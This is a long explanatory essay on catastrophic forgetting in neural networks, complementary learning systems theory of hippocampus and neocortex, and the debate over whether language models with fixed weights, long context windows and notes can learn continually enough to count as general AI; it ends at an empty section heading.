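# Complementary learning systems and catastrophic forgetting as a barrier to general AI

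## Why neural networks forget, and what continual learning means

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when an artificial neural network trains on something new. Older papers call it catastrophic interference. Psychologists described it at the end of the 1980s, while testing such networks as models of human memory. People also forget, but mostly gradually, and they keep learning throughout life while retaining and building on what they already know. This ability is called continual learning. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) attributes it to a division of labour between the hippocampus, which stores new experiences quickly, and the neocortex, which learns general structure slowly. Some researchers and commentators conclude that AI systems without a comparable pair of systems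 cannot learn continually, and so cannot be general. Whether this follows depends on what causes the forgetting and on how "continual learning" and "general" are defined.

### Learning by small corrections

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the activity of one unit influences the next. The weights start as random numbers. During training, the network receives an example, and a program compares the output with the desired one and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program usually calculates each weight's share of the error by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output layer. After many corrections, the weights jointly store everything the network has learned. No weight stores a single fact, and most weights contribute to most answers.

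A network with one unit and two inputs shows how learning one item can damage what was learned about another. The output is the first input times the first weight plus the second input times the second weight, and both weights are 0.5. Item A has the input (1, 1) and correctly gives 1. Item B has the input (1, 0) and should give 0, but the unit gives 0.5. The training rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. B's second input is 0, so training on B changes only the first weight, which falls step by step to 0. The output for B is now correct, but the output for A also depends on the first weight and has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

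The remedy is to bring A back and alternate, training on each item until its output is right:

| Stage | Weights | Output for A (should be 1) | Output for B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| After B alone | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A again | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| B again | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| A again | (0.125, 0.875) | 1 | 0.125 |
| B again | (0, 0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |
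| After many more rounds | close to (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Each round halves the remaining error on A. This is interleaved training, which mixes old examples with new ones, and it converges to (0, 1), the only pair of weights that suits both items. Training on B alone doesn't reach that pair because it stops at the nearest weights that suit B. But interleaving requires keeping the old items, and it is slow. According to *A complementary systems account of word learning*, a network of this kind learns a new item only gradually, over many presentations, and only if the old items keep recurring in between.

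How much B damages A depends on how much their inputs overlap, measured as the sum of the products of their matching elements. For (1, 1) and (1, 0) the sum is 1, so lowering the output for B by 0.5 also lowers the output for A by 0.5. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), which share no active element, the sum is 0, so training on either one leaves the output for the other unchanged. Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, gives the general rule that inputs whose products add up to zero do not interfere in a network with one layer of weights, and that careful settings can make this largely true of deeper networks too.

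The overlap that causes forgetting also lets a network respond sensibly to new inputs, because a new input uses weights that similar inputs have already shaped. A lookup table, with a separate slot for every item, never overwrites anything but cannot generalise. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, found the same trade-off in most of the early remedies. They worked by reducing overlap, for instance by letting only a few units respond to each item. This reduced forgetting, but in some of the tests the networks generalised less well and were worse at telling items apart.

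Deeper networks can also forget after only a small change to their weights. French describes learning as movement through a space of possible weight settings. The network first settles at a point that suits the old items, then moves to one that suits the new. In practice, the ground between the two has cliffs, where even a small step ruins what the network knew, whereas a short move over smooth ground would do little harm.

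### The first demonstrations

McCloskey and Cohen published the best-known demonstration of catastrophic forgetting in 1989. As French recounts it, they trained a standard backpropagation network on the seventeen "ones" addition facts, 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it only on the seventeen "twos" facts. Within one to five learning trials, accuracy on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by fifteen trials it was zero. Performance suffered in the first trials even on 1+2 and 2+1, which belong to both sets.

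Their other experiment was modeled on a 1959 study of human memory, in which Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as *dax* with *regal*) and then pair the same syllables with different adjectives. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually, but the network forgot it at once. When tested on an old pairing, it tended to produce something close to the new adjective.

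Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, approached the problem through recognition tests, where people study items one after another and later have to tell them from items they have not seen. His networks learned to reproduce each studied pattern at the output. They rapidly forgot well-learned patterns as new ones came in. More learning also did not reliably help them distinguish studied from unstudied items, and sometimes made them worse at it. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network that started with some prior learning and one that received information about context, but none solved these problems.

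These results hold up, but they are weaker evidence about neural networks in general than their fame suggests, partly because of how forgetting was measured. French notes that both early studies counted an old item as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its correct value. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old items. It often needed very little retraining, which means that much of the old learning had survived. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) also cites their finding that the addition result looks less severe on a relearning measure. French adds that later work found forgetting that was not so easily reversed, so the problem remains even under the milder measure.

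Forgetting also depends on the learning rule. Kortge trained networks on fifteen random patterns, one at a time, and tested them after a single pass through the list. He compared ordinary backpropagation with his own rule, which changes weights only from the parts of a pattern that the network has not yet learned to reproduce. His rule produced very little interference, even when the patterns were similar, but it learned each pattern more slowly. With ordinary backpropagation, larger networks forgot less when the patterns were random, but size did not help when the patterns were similar. Kortge thought Ratcliff's networks forgot so badly partly because they had small starting weights and units whose activity ran from 0 to 1.

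Ruiz-Garcia (2022), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, returned to the addition facts. He argued that a child who has learned to add does not treat the ones and the twos as separate subjects, so a network that does must be memorising answers. He built a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit, carrying as it goes, with sixteen adjustable numbers that set the rules for each step. He trained it for 2,000 steps on the ones and then 2,000 on the twos, and its error on the ones kept falling while it trained on the twos. But he had built the outline of the addition procedure into the network beforehand. The result shows that forgetting depends on how well a network's structure suits its task, and it leaves open what happens when nobody knows the right structure in advance.

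### Stability and plasticity

Any memory system has to take in new information without damaging the old. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe two opposite ways it can fail. If the system is too plastic, meaning too ready to change, new learning keeps erasing the old, and catastrophic forgetting is the extreme case. If it is too stable, it cannot properly absorb anything new. They call this entrenchment and link it to the finding that adults process words they learned early in life faster and more accurately than words they learned later.

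In the networks they discuss, entrenchment has a simple cause. Each unit's output follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and the size of any correction depends on the steepness of the curve at the current output. At an output of 0.5 the slope is 0.25. At 0.99 it is about 0.01, so the unit corrects itself some twenty-five times more slowly even if its output is completely wrong. Early training pushes units towards the flat ends of the curve, and there they stick. When Mermillod and colleagues added a constant 0.1 to the slope, the advantage of early-learned items disappeared from their simulations, and it came back when they took the constant away. (An earlier team had found the advantage even with a constant added, which they put down to possible differences in the training sets.)

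Kortge's experiments suggest that the flat ends that hinder new learning also protect old memories, at least in small networks of this type. His networks forgot less when they started with larger weights, which push units towards the flat ends.

### How a language model learns, and when it stops

Developers train large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages before releasing them. In pretraining, they run an enormous body of text through the network and adjust its weights so that it predicts each next piece of text. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists the shorter stages that follow: midtraining, which eases the transition between kinds of data, then supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, then reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

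After the developer releases the model, its weights no longer change. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that even telling a chatbot it did a good job leaves its weights unchanged. The article considers this a benefit, because if every conversation altered the weights, malicious users could easily teach the model to be racist, and enough well-meant updates would probably make it forget its original training. To teach the model something new, the developer trains again, either from the beginning on old and new data together or by continuing from the existing weights with some old data mixed in. Both are interleaved training on a very large scale. Fine-tuning on new material alone risks the forgetting that the addition facts illustrate. *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a general model that, after fine-tuning on mathematics,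 may do better at mathematics and worse at things it could do before. How badly large models suffer from this is disputed.

A model with fixed weights can still adapt, within limits. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. If the window contains a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, the model will often follow their pattern. This is in-context learning, which OpenAI first demonstrated with its model GPT-3 in 2020. It changes no weights, so it cannot overwrite anything the model has already learned, but it also leaves nothing behind for the next conversation unless other software has saved notes. Context windows have grown a great deal. According to Transformer, several hold one to two million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and two million tokens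 is about 25 novels.

### Three meanings of continual learning

People who ask whether AI can learn continually may mean any of three abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

The oldest concern is to avoid forgetting. In Guo and colleagues' formal setup, tasks arrive one after another, and the model sees only the current task's data while training. It is then tested on every task so far, without being told which task each question belongs to. Let a(t, k) be its score on task k after training on tasks 1 to t. The usual summary is backward transfer, the average of a(T, k) − a(k, k) over all tasks k before the latest task, T. It measures how much the scores on old tasks have changed since the model learned them. McCloskey and Cohen's network fell from 100% to 0% on the ones addition facts, so its backward transfer was −100 percentage points, the worst possible. A positive value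 means that later learning improved performance on earlier tasks, as it did for Ruiz-Garcia's adding network.

A continual learner must also stay able to learn. A model whose weights never change cannot forget in this sense, but that does not make it a continual learner. Loss of plasticity is a network's declining ability to learn new things after long training. It is related to the entrenchment that Mermillod and colleagues described, in which earlier learning gets in the way of later learning. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* treats loss of plasticity as no less serious than forgetting, but not as a fixed property of neural networks. Common techniques, such as steadily shrinking the weights during training, reduce it substantially, and some researchers suspect that the abrupt switches between tasks in laboratory tests cause it.

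The remaining ability is using what one has already learned to get better at learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may deepen her understanding of the old ones. According to the essay, current language models are weakest at this. They have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they learn an entirely new field less efficiently and reliably than that experience should allow. There is also no general method for carrying what a model learns in one context window into later work.

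Complementary learning systems theory explains the division between hippocampus and neocortex largely as a solution to forgetting. If large networks turned out to forget very little, the theory would be a much weaker account of what AI lacks, but the complaint that models do not build on their experience would still apply.

The term "general AI" is no more settled. Some definitions are based on performance, so a system qualifies if it can do what skilled people do across most fields, however it acquired the ability. Under these definitions, whether fixed weights and a long context window are enough is an open factual question, and according to the same essay, continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new area more efficiently than a language model does, but the model may still reach new results in it. Other definitions are based on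 the ability to learn unfamiliar skills. Under these, a system that cannot learn continually, in the sense of building on what it has learned, falls short almost by definition, however well it performs when released.

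## The case that intelligence needs both fast memory and slow consolidation

The claim that general AI needs two memory systems goes back to a brain operation. In 1957 the surgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described a patient known as H.M. Scoville had removed large parts of H.M.'s hippocampus and the surrounding tissue on both sides of the brain to control his epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could not form lasting memories of new events, and he had lost much of his memory of the weeks and months before the operation. His intelligence and older memories seemed intact.

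### Memories that outgrow the hippocampus

McClelland and colleagues started from what amnesic patients like H.M. can and cannot learn. These patients do very badly at learning arbitrary pairs of words and struggle to learn new facts. Yet they still acquire skills over several sessions, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror or reading mirror-reversed print. After studying items built on a common pattern, they judge as well as healthy people whether a new item fits it. Even severe amnesics can gradually learn material that is repeated often enough. So some part of the brain outside the hippocampus learns slowly and is good at finding what many examples have in common.

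The loss of memories from before the injury matters even more to the theory. It is worst for recent events and lessens for older ones, and in some severe cases it reaches back fifteen years or more. Researchers can't control when patients are injured, so the cleanest evidence comes from animals.

In 1992 Kim and Fanselow put rats in an unfamiliar cage and gave them fifteen tones, each paired with a shock to the feet. After 1, 7, 14 or 28 days they destroyed the hippocampus in some rats and performed a sham operation on others. A week later they returned the rats to the cage, without tones or shocks, and measured how long each froze in fear. Rats that lost the hippocampus after one day showed hardly any fear of the cage, and those that lost it later showed progressively more. Rats without a hippocampus still feared the tone, apparently because this simpler association doesn't depend on the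 hippocampus.

Zola-Morgan and Squire found a similar but weaker pattern in monkeys. The monkeys learned which object in each of 100 pairs of junk objects earned food. They learned the pairs in five batches, on average between fifteen weeks and one week before surgery. Guessing would give a score of 50%. Intact monkeys later chose correctly about 80% of the time on the most recent batches and about 70% on the oldest. Monkeys without the hippocampal system scored in the low 60s on the most recent batch and about 70% on a batch learned eleven weeks before surgery.

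Animals with hippocampal damage remember older things better than recent ones, so the memory trace outside the hippocampus must have grown stronger after the experience. This strengthening is consolidation. Fading alone could not explain the result. If each experience left a strong trace in the hippocampus that faded fast and a weak one in the neocortex that faded slowly, removing the hippocampus would do the most harm to recent memories, as the experiments found. But the damaged animals would still remember recent things best, because the weak trace could only fade.

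The comparable human data are harder to interpret. In 1979, Squire and Cohen tested depressed patients' memory of television shows that had run for a single season. They tested the patients before or after electroconvulsive treatment, which disrupts the hippocampus. The treatment impaired memory for recent shows more than for older ones, and this gradient spanned years. McClelland and colleagues caution that severe depression may have kept the patients from taking in the latest shows, and that the treatment may have affected more than the hippocampus.

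### The penguin

McClelland and colleagues asked why, if memories end up in the neocortex anyway, the brain doesn't store them there at once, and why the transfer takes so long. They looked for answers in a small network, designed by the psychologist David Rumelhart, that learns facts about living things.

The network receives a concept, such as *robin*, and a relation (*isa*, *has*, *can* or *is*), and has to switch on the output units that complete the sentence. For *robin can*, these are *grow*, *move* and *fly*. A layer of eight units sits between the concept and the output, and its pattern of activity is the network's internal representation of the concept. McClelland and colleagues trained the network on the whole set of facts 500 times, changing the weights a little after each fact.

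They then checked which concepts had similar patterns. After 25 passes the arrangement was nearly random, with *oak* closer to *canary* than to *pine*. After 200 the network had separated plants from animals. By 500 it had the full hierarchy, with the two trees together, the two birds together, and trees closer to flowers than to any animal. This hierarchy, which was not built into the network's wiring, emerged because concepts that call for similar answers ended up with similar patterns. Children's concepts also develop from coarse distinctions to fine ones, according to experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil in the 1970s.

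Shared patterns let the network infer facts it was never taught. When the researchers added *sparrow* and taught the network only what a sparrow is, mixed in with the other facts, the network gave the sparrow a pattern like those of the robin and the canary. It then answered correctly what a sparrow has and can do. Where the robin and the canary differ, it gave an answer in between.

McClelland and colleagues then taught the trained network about the penguin, a bird that can swim but not fly, in two ways, using the same learning rate for both. In one version, they repeatedly presented only the penguin facts. In the other, they added the penguin facts to the full set and continued training as before.

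The network learned about the penguin much faster when the penguin was taught alone, but it came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish swim and don't fly, but its answers about the other birds got much worse. With interleaved training, the network learned about the penguin slowly, gaining less from each presentation, but its existing knowledge showed at most a slight hint of interference. The network had time to adjust the patterns of similar animals and make room for an exception.

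The damage was less severe than when McCloskey and Cohen's network learned a second list of word pairs, and the penguin is a hard case because it contradicts what the network knows about birds. A later revision of the theory allows the neocortex to learn quickly when new facts fit old ones. There was also a hint that similar interference can happen in real brains. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich had told the team that highly repetitive practice of a single movement blurs the distinctions between neurons in the part of the sensory cortex involved and causes loss of control over the limb. Practicing a range of exercises can reverse this in monkeys and people. Merzenich's report was a personal communication in 1995, so its weight depends on the studies behind it.

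McClelland and colleagues also argue that slow learning should matter beyond this one network, because a single experience is a noisy sample of the world and a learner has to average over many. Suppose a weight estimates an average by moving a fraction ε of the way towards each new observation. If ε is 1, the weight equals the latest observation. If ε is 0.1, the estimate eventually becomes about as accurate as a plain average of 19 observations, and if ε is 0.01, about 199. Some structure is so faint that a learner needs far more observations. In one model of how visual neurons develop, it took about 8,000 input patterns to find out which way the weights should change.

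The other reason to change the weights in small steps is that the best change to one weight depends on the values of the others, which are changing too. Large steps can therefore undo each other's effects, and the network may swing back and forth without improving.

A learner with a single set of shared weights needs small weight changes to discover general structure but a large change to remember something that happened once.

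### A fast store that feeds a slow one

McClelland and colleagues propose that different parts of the brain meet these needs. An event produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex. The hippocampus receives a compressed version and stores it through large, quick changes in its own connections. Later, a fragment of the event, such as the place where it happened, can reactivate the stored version, and connections back to the neocortex then recreate the rest of the pattern there. Each time this happens, during recall or at rest, the connections within the neocortex change a little. After enough repetitions, the neocortex can recreate the memory without the hippocampus.

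They condensed this account into a few equations. Let S_h(t) be the strength of a memory in the hippocampus t days after the event, and S_c(t) its strength in the neocortex. The hippocampal trace decays at a constant rate D_h:

S_h(t) = S_h(0) · e^(−D_h · t)

Each day the cortical trace changes by

C · S_h(t) · [1 − S_c(t)] − D_c · S_c(t)

The constant C is the rate of consolidation, which depends on how often the hippocampus reinstates a memory and how much each reinstatement changes the neocortex. A fading hippocampal trace triggers fewer reinstatements, so C is multiplied by S_h(t). The factor in square brackets shrinks the gains as the cortical trace approaches its maximum of 1, and the last term is forgetting in the neocortex.

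To recall something, the brain uses the hippocampus if it can and otherwise the neocortex. With a good enough cue, the chance of success is S_h + (1 − S_h) · S_c, to which the full model adds lucky guesses. For the frightened rats, the best fit had starting strengths of 0.8 in the hippocampus and 0.03 in the neocortex, with D_h = 0.05, D_c = 0.011 and C = 0.04. Working through the equations one day at a time gives these values:

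| Days since the shocks | Hippocampal strength | Cortical strength | Chance of recall using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 28 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

A rat that loses its hippocampus keeps only the memory stored in its cortex. That memory has almost no strength one day after learning and is more than five times as strong after four weeks, so the rat remembers the cage better when the loss comes later, as it did in the experiment. An intact rat's total memory fades over the same period.

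The fitted rates differ widely between studies. The half-life of the hippocampal trace, calculated from D_h, is about three days for rats that had picked up a taste for cinnamon or chocolate food from another rat, two weeks for the frightened rats, nearly three weeks for the monkeys, and almost two years for the people tested on television shows. McClelland and colleagues suggest that a painful shock leaves a more durable trace than learning what another rat ate. They also suggest that long-lived animals with more to learn may need a slower neocortex, and that learning may slow with age, since the best running average makes smaller adjustments as observations accumulate.

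These fits are a weak test of the theory. The model has five adjustable parameters for each experiment, and each experiment supplies only a handful of data points. An earlier simulation of the frightened rats in the same paper assumed that the hippocampal trace didn't decay at all, and it fitted about as well. The researchers also treated the hippocampus as a black box that supplies the neocortex with examples instead of simulating it, and they acknowledge that nobody knew how often real brains reinstate a memory. The equations show that the theory can produce the observed pattern, but evidence that living brains work this way has to come from elsewhere.

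### Sparse codes

A fast store can also suffer catastrophic forgetting, and the hippocampus has to hold some memories for years while it takes in new ones. According to the theory, it avoids most interference by using sparse patterns, in which only a small fraction of neurons is active at a time.

If each pattern activates a random fraction *a* of the units, two patterns share on average a fraction *a* of their active units, because each unit active in one has a probability *a* of being active in the other. In a network of 1,000 units with 20% activity, each pattern uses 200 units, and two patterns share about 40 of them. With 2% activity, each pattern uses 20 units, and two patterns share 0.4 of a unit on average. Most pairs then have no unit in common, so storing one pattern hardly affects the other.

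Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland's 2016 update of the theory, *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, collects estimates of the share of neurons active at a time in different brain regions. The share is 7 to 10% in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies the hippocampus with its input. Within the hippocampus, it is about 0.5 to 1% in the dentate gyrus, where incoming patterns first spread out, and about 2.5% in the next region, CA3.

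Real experiences are not random, however. Two visits to the same café produce similar patterns in the neocortex, and the hippocampus has to store them separately. It does this with neurons that respond only to particular combinations of inputs. Suppose there are five input units and ten combination units, one for each possible pair of inputs. If one event activates inputs 1, 2 and 3, and another activates inputs 2, 3 and 4, they share two of their three active inputs. The first event activates the combination units for pairs 1-2, 1-3 and 2-3, and the second activates those for 2-3, 2-4 and 3-4, so they share only one of three. The dentate gyrus is well suited to this because it has many more cells than the area that feeds it. In rodents, about a million granule cells receive input from only about 200,000 neurons in the entorhinal cortex.

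This separation also makes the hippocampus poor at generalising. The sparrow inherited the properties of other birds because its pattern overlapped with theirs, and a store that keeps all patterns apart loses that benefit. Kumaran and colleagues add that the hippocampus has limited capacity, and conclude that neither system would be enough alone.

### Replay during sleep

The theory depends on the hippocampus repeatedly presenting its memories to the neocortex. In 1971 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that this happens overnight, and by 1995 there was some evidence. Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 neurons at once in the hippocampus of rats exploring an enclosure. Neurons that fired together during exploration tended to fire together afterwards, while the rats rested or slept somewhere else. The pattern was absent in sleep before the exploration, so the experience must have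 produced it.

The reactivation comes in short bursts called sharp waves, each lasting about a tenth of a second. In 1995 there was little direct evidence that it reached the neocortex. Two decades later, Kumaran and colleagues could cite recordings of coordinated replay in the hippocampus and visual cortex. The replayed sequences run about twenty times faster than the original experience, so the brain can repeat a single event many times in one sleep. Several teams have also interrupted the bursts in rats and found that this impaired consolidation, which is better evidence than recordings alone that replay helps build lasting memories.

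Replay favours places where the rat found a reward. It sometimes joins parts of different routes into a shortcut, or runs through places that the rat has seen but never visited. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this lets an animal learn from events according to their importance rather than just their frequency. Their example is a child who knows many friendly dogs and then meets a vicious one. If the neocortex learned only from frequency, the friendly dogs would outweigh the vicious one, but repeated replay could give that one encounter enough weight to change what the child believes about dogs. They suggest that post-traumatic stress disorder may be the same process running out of control.

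Kumaran and colleagues call it an open question which memories the brain mixes with a new one, and this gap in the evidence matters for the whole theory. In the penguin simulation, the network kept its old knowledge because the old facts stayed in the training mix. Most recordings, however, show the replay of recent experiences, and replaying only these would be close to teaching the network about the penguin alone. The old material might come from other memories still in the hippocampus, from patterns that the neocortex generates from its own knowledge, or from daily life, in which most old facts keep turning up.

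### From brains to machines

Two of the three scientists behind the 2016 update worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, including its co-founder Demis Hassabis. The update opens with the statement that "intelligent agents must possess two learning systems", where "agents" covers machines as well as animals. It gives the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole and should avoid the place from then on, without needing a second encounter. A network that learns by small corrections can't do this, and a correction large enough to learn from one encounter might damage what it knows about other, harmless animals.

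DeepMind had already built a program along these lines, the Deep Q-Network, which learned to play dozens of Atari video games, many of them at human level. It stored recent moments of play in a buffer and trained on random samples from it, mixed with new play, whereas a neural network normally learns from each moment as it happens and then discards it. Without the buffer, the program performed at most about 30% as well. In a statement quoted by Research & Development World, Kumaran said it used "a memory buffer akin to the hippocampus".

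The result is strong evidence that replay helps this kind of network learn, but the buffer did less than a hippocampus does. It supplied mixed training examples, the role the theory gives to replay. The program didn't look up a particular past moment to decide what to do next, so it could not have avoided the lion after a single meeting. Other systems of the period came closer to what the hippocampus does. The Neural Turing Machine, for example, is a network that writes items to a separate memory and retrieves them by their similarity to a cue, much as the hippocampus can recall a whole event from a fragment.

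The theory has also shaped work on language models. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) lists the papers of 1995 and 2016, and one by Hassabis and colleagues from 2017, among the work that treats human sleep as a model for machine learning. Its method for consolidating a model's memories builds on the same idea. The paper compares language models with patients who have anterograde amnesia, who know the distant past and the immediate present but cannot form new lasting memories. A language model likewise has only what its weights stored during training and what is in its context window. The comparison comes from an earlier paper by Behrouz (2025).

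The comparison is accurate about the missing transfer, but it fails in two other ways. H.M. could still learn slowly. He got better at mirror drawing with practice, and patients like him can acquire facts through enough repetition. A deployed model with fixed weights can't learn even slowly, but its context window can hold the text of many books, far more than an amnesic patient can keep in mind.

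### Three claims of different strength

People cite this research to support claims that need very different amounts of evidence. The most modest is that mammals learn with a fast hippocampus and a slow neocortex. McClelland and colleagues argued for this in 1995, though they presented their account as provisionally correct in its essentials. They made no claim about what AI needs, but their argument for slow, interleaved learning applies to any system that stores knowledge in shared weights, so others could easily extend it to machines.

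Kumaran and colleagues make a stronger claim, that machines would benefit from a comparable pair of systems. The Atari results support this, at least for learning video games. In their paper on sleep for language models, Behrouz and colleagues argue that a continual learner needs periods of rest to consolidate what it has taken in. They don't say that a machine without such periods can never be general.

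The strongest version of the case is that no machine can be general without both systems, and Kumaran and colleagues come closest to making it. Besides their opening statement, they write that solving continual learning could count as a prerequisite for artificial agents "we would consider truly intelligent". They don't use the term "general AI", and their paper appeared four years before GPT-3. Their evidence from machines shows a benefit but doesn't establish that both systems are necessary. Neural networks with a replay buffer or an external memory did better than similar networks without them, but this doesn't rule out other ways to get the same result.

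### The argument in four premises

Applied to today's language models, the strong claim combines points from several of these papers:

1. Networks with shared weights forget old material when they train on new material in sequence.
2. General intelligence requires continual learning.
3. Only a separate fast store, together with consolidation into a slow one, makes continual learning possible.
4. Language models have no equivalent of this pair.

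If premises 2, 3 and 4 are true, then language models as currently built are not generally intelligent. Premise 1 supports premise 3 by explaining why a single network can't simply keep learning.

H.M. is an awkward case for premise 2. After the operation he could barely learn new facts, yet his intellect was intact, and few people would say that he had stopped being generally intelligent. Supporters of the premise can reply that he had built up his abilities over decades with a working hippocampus, and that he could no longer have mastered a new profession. But a language model also acquires its abilities before its weights stop changing. Premise 2 therefore depends on the standard for general intelligence. A standard that H.M. meets because of what he had already learned might also be met by a model that had learned enough before release, while one that requires the ability to master new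 fields excludes them both.

Premise 3 depends mostly on the word "only". The penguin simulation shows that a network needs access to old examples while it learns new ones, but it doesn't show where those examples have to come from. In their consolidation simulations, McClelland and colleagues kept presenting the old background patterns to the network even after removing the hippocampus. An animal can't carry a copy of everything it has experienced, but a company can keep its training data on disk and mix it with new material.

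The lion example makes a better case for a separate fast store, because a slow learner can't act on something that happened once, however much its training is interleaved. But it doesn't show that the contents must then move into a slow store. Whether they must depends on the limits of the fast store. Kumaran and colleagues say the hippocampus has limited capacity and generalises poorly. A machine's store could be much larger, and a network that has already learned a great deal could generalise from the stored items when it reads them. Evidence from rats can't establish whether that would work well enough in machines.

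Premise 4 also needs more precise wording. Behrouz and colleagues describe in-context learning as an efficient and successful form of continual learning, limited by the size of the context window. A language model therefore has something like a fast store, because it can use a fact after reading it once, but it lacks a way to move that fact into its weights.

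## The case that a frozen model with context, retrieval and notes is enough

Some people who build language models, or follow them closely, think this missing transfer matters much less than the theory suggests. They argue that a model that learned enough before release can pick up the rest of a job by reading, and that ordinary software can keep its notes from one day to the next. Most of them were arguing with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In June 2025 Patel wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his show, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips. He rated their work five out of ten and complained that it didn't improve, because the models, unlike a human assistant, had no lasting way to learn from feedback.

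### What Amodei, Lambert and Mowshowitz claim

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the complaint in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He asked his interviewer to imagine a Nobel-winning biologist who can no longer read a new textbook or absorb new information, which is in effect H.M.'s condition. Ten million such people, he said, would still make a lot of breakthroughs.

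Amodei then said that models do learn within a conversation, though their weights stay the same, and that nothing in principle prevents a context window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He said this would fill many of the gaps, though not all. As a precedent, he pointed to reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until developers applied reinforcement learning and let the models write things down as they worked. He said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning too was "not as difficult as it seems", but he didn't say what the evidence was. Transformer quotes the remark without the "maybe". He had also just described training methods that update the weights, so he was predicting that developers would solve continual learning, not claiming that context windows already had.

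Amodei made a fuller argument in February 2026, in Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential*. Patel asked when a model would match a video editor who has spent six months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei's answer relied on two things models already have. Pretraining and reinforcement learning give a model broad skills before it starts any job, through a process he places somewhere between human evolution and human learning. In-context learning then takes the place of learning on the job, though he called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He said the two together "may just be enough" for a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a large population of AI workers as able as Nobel laureates. He wasn't sure, and allowed that there might be gaps. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of a solution within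 a year or two.

Amodei's evidence came from programming. He said that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write any code, and that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, seldom complain that the model lacks a year's experience at their firm. Patel objected that programming is a special case, because a codebase is already a written memory of the work. Amodei thought this conceded the point, because if the codebase holds what a new employee takes six months to learn, the model learned it all by reading. That is a good reply for jobs that leave a full written record. For the video editor, Amodei had to suppose that the model would assemble the record itself by going through earlier interviews and past edits, reading reactions online and questioning the staff. His account of productivity at Anthropic also comes from the company that makes the tool.

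In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, objects to the comparison with people. He argues that developers have stopped copying human intelligence, much as the makers of a Boeing 737 aren't trying to build a bird. He thinks today's systems already amount to general AI, and he expects that scaling them up will let them learn continually, though not in the way humans do. He notes that ChatGPT's memory feature had already become much more useful to him. The analogy shows that a machine can sometimes do without the biological method, but not that larger models with better memory features will work.

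The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, answered Patel's examples one at a time. Patel had noticed that when he wrote an essay with a model and replaced its bad paragraphs with his own, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs, but the next session started from nothing. Mowshowitz suggested collecting such examples and putting them in the context window at the start. Patel had also seen Claude Code undo a hard-won improvement after condensing a long session, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement. Mowshowitz replied that human programmers write the reason in a comment beside the code, and that a model would then see it whenever it was about to change that code. He didn't know yet whether this worked.

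He also thought Patel's hundred hours were little compared with what employers spend on people, some of whom take years to become worth their pay. He agreed that continual learning was unsolved, but expected models without it to transform the economy anyway, as people adapted their work to what the models can do. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the models were failing at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as getting confused or handling long tasks badly. But Greenblatt thought the inability to learn could be what limited the models on Patel's podcast chores.

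### Learning from the context window

Each layer of a language model uses fixed weights to compute a query, a key and a value for every token, each a list of numbers. The query works as a search request, the key as a label for searches to match, and the value as the content the layer passes on. To process a token, the layer performs an operation called attention. It multiplies that token's query, element by element, with the key of each earlier token and adds up the products. It then converts these sums into shares that add up to 1 and averages the earlier tokens' values in those proportions. After many such layers, the model produces its next token.

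The weights fix how the network computes these lists, but the lists also depend on the text, so the model can draw on new information in the text. Suppose a firm files complaints under its own codes, and a user pastes in twenty complaints with their codes, followed by a new one about a late parcel. Attention can give large shares to the earlier complaints about late parcels and to the code that follows them. The model then answers with that code, although nobody trained it on the firm's system. Amodei recalls giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas. It continued the pattern, in effect fitting a rough formula to numbers it had never seen.

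### The cost of a long window

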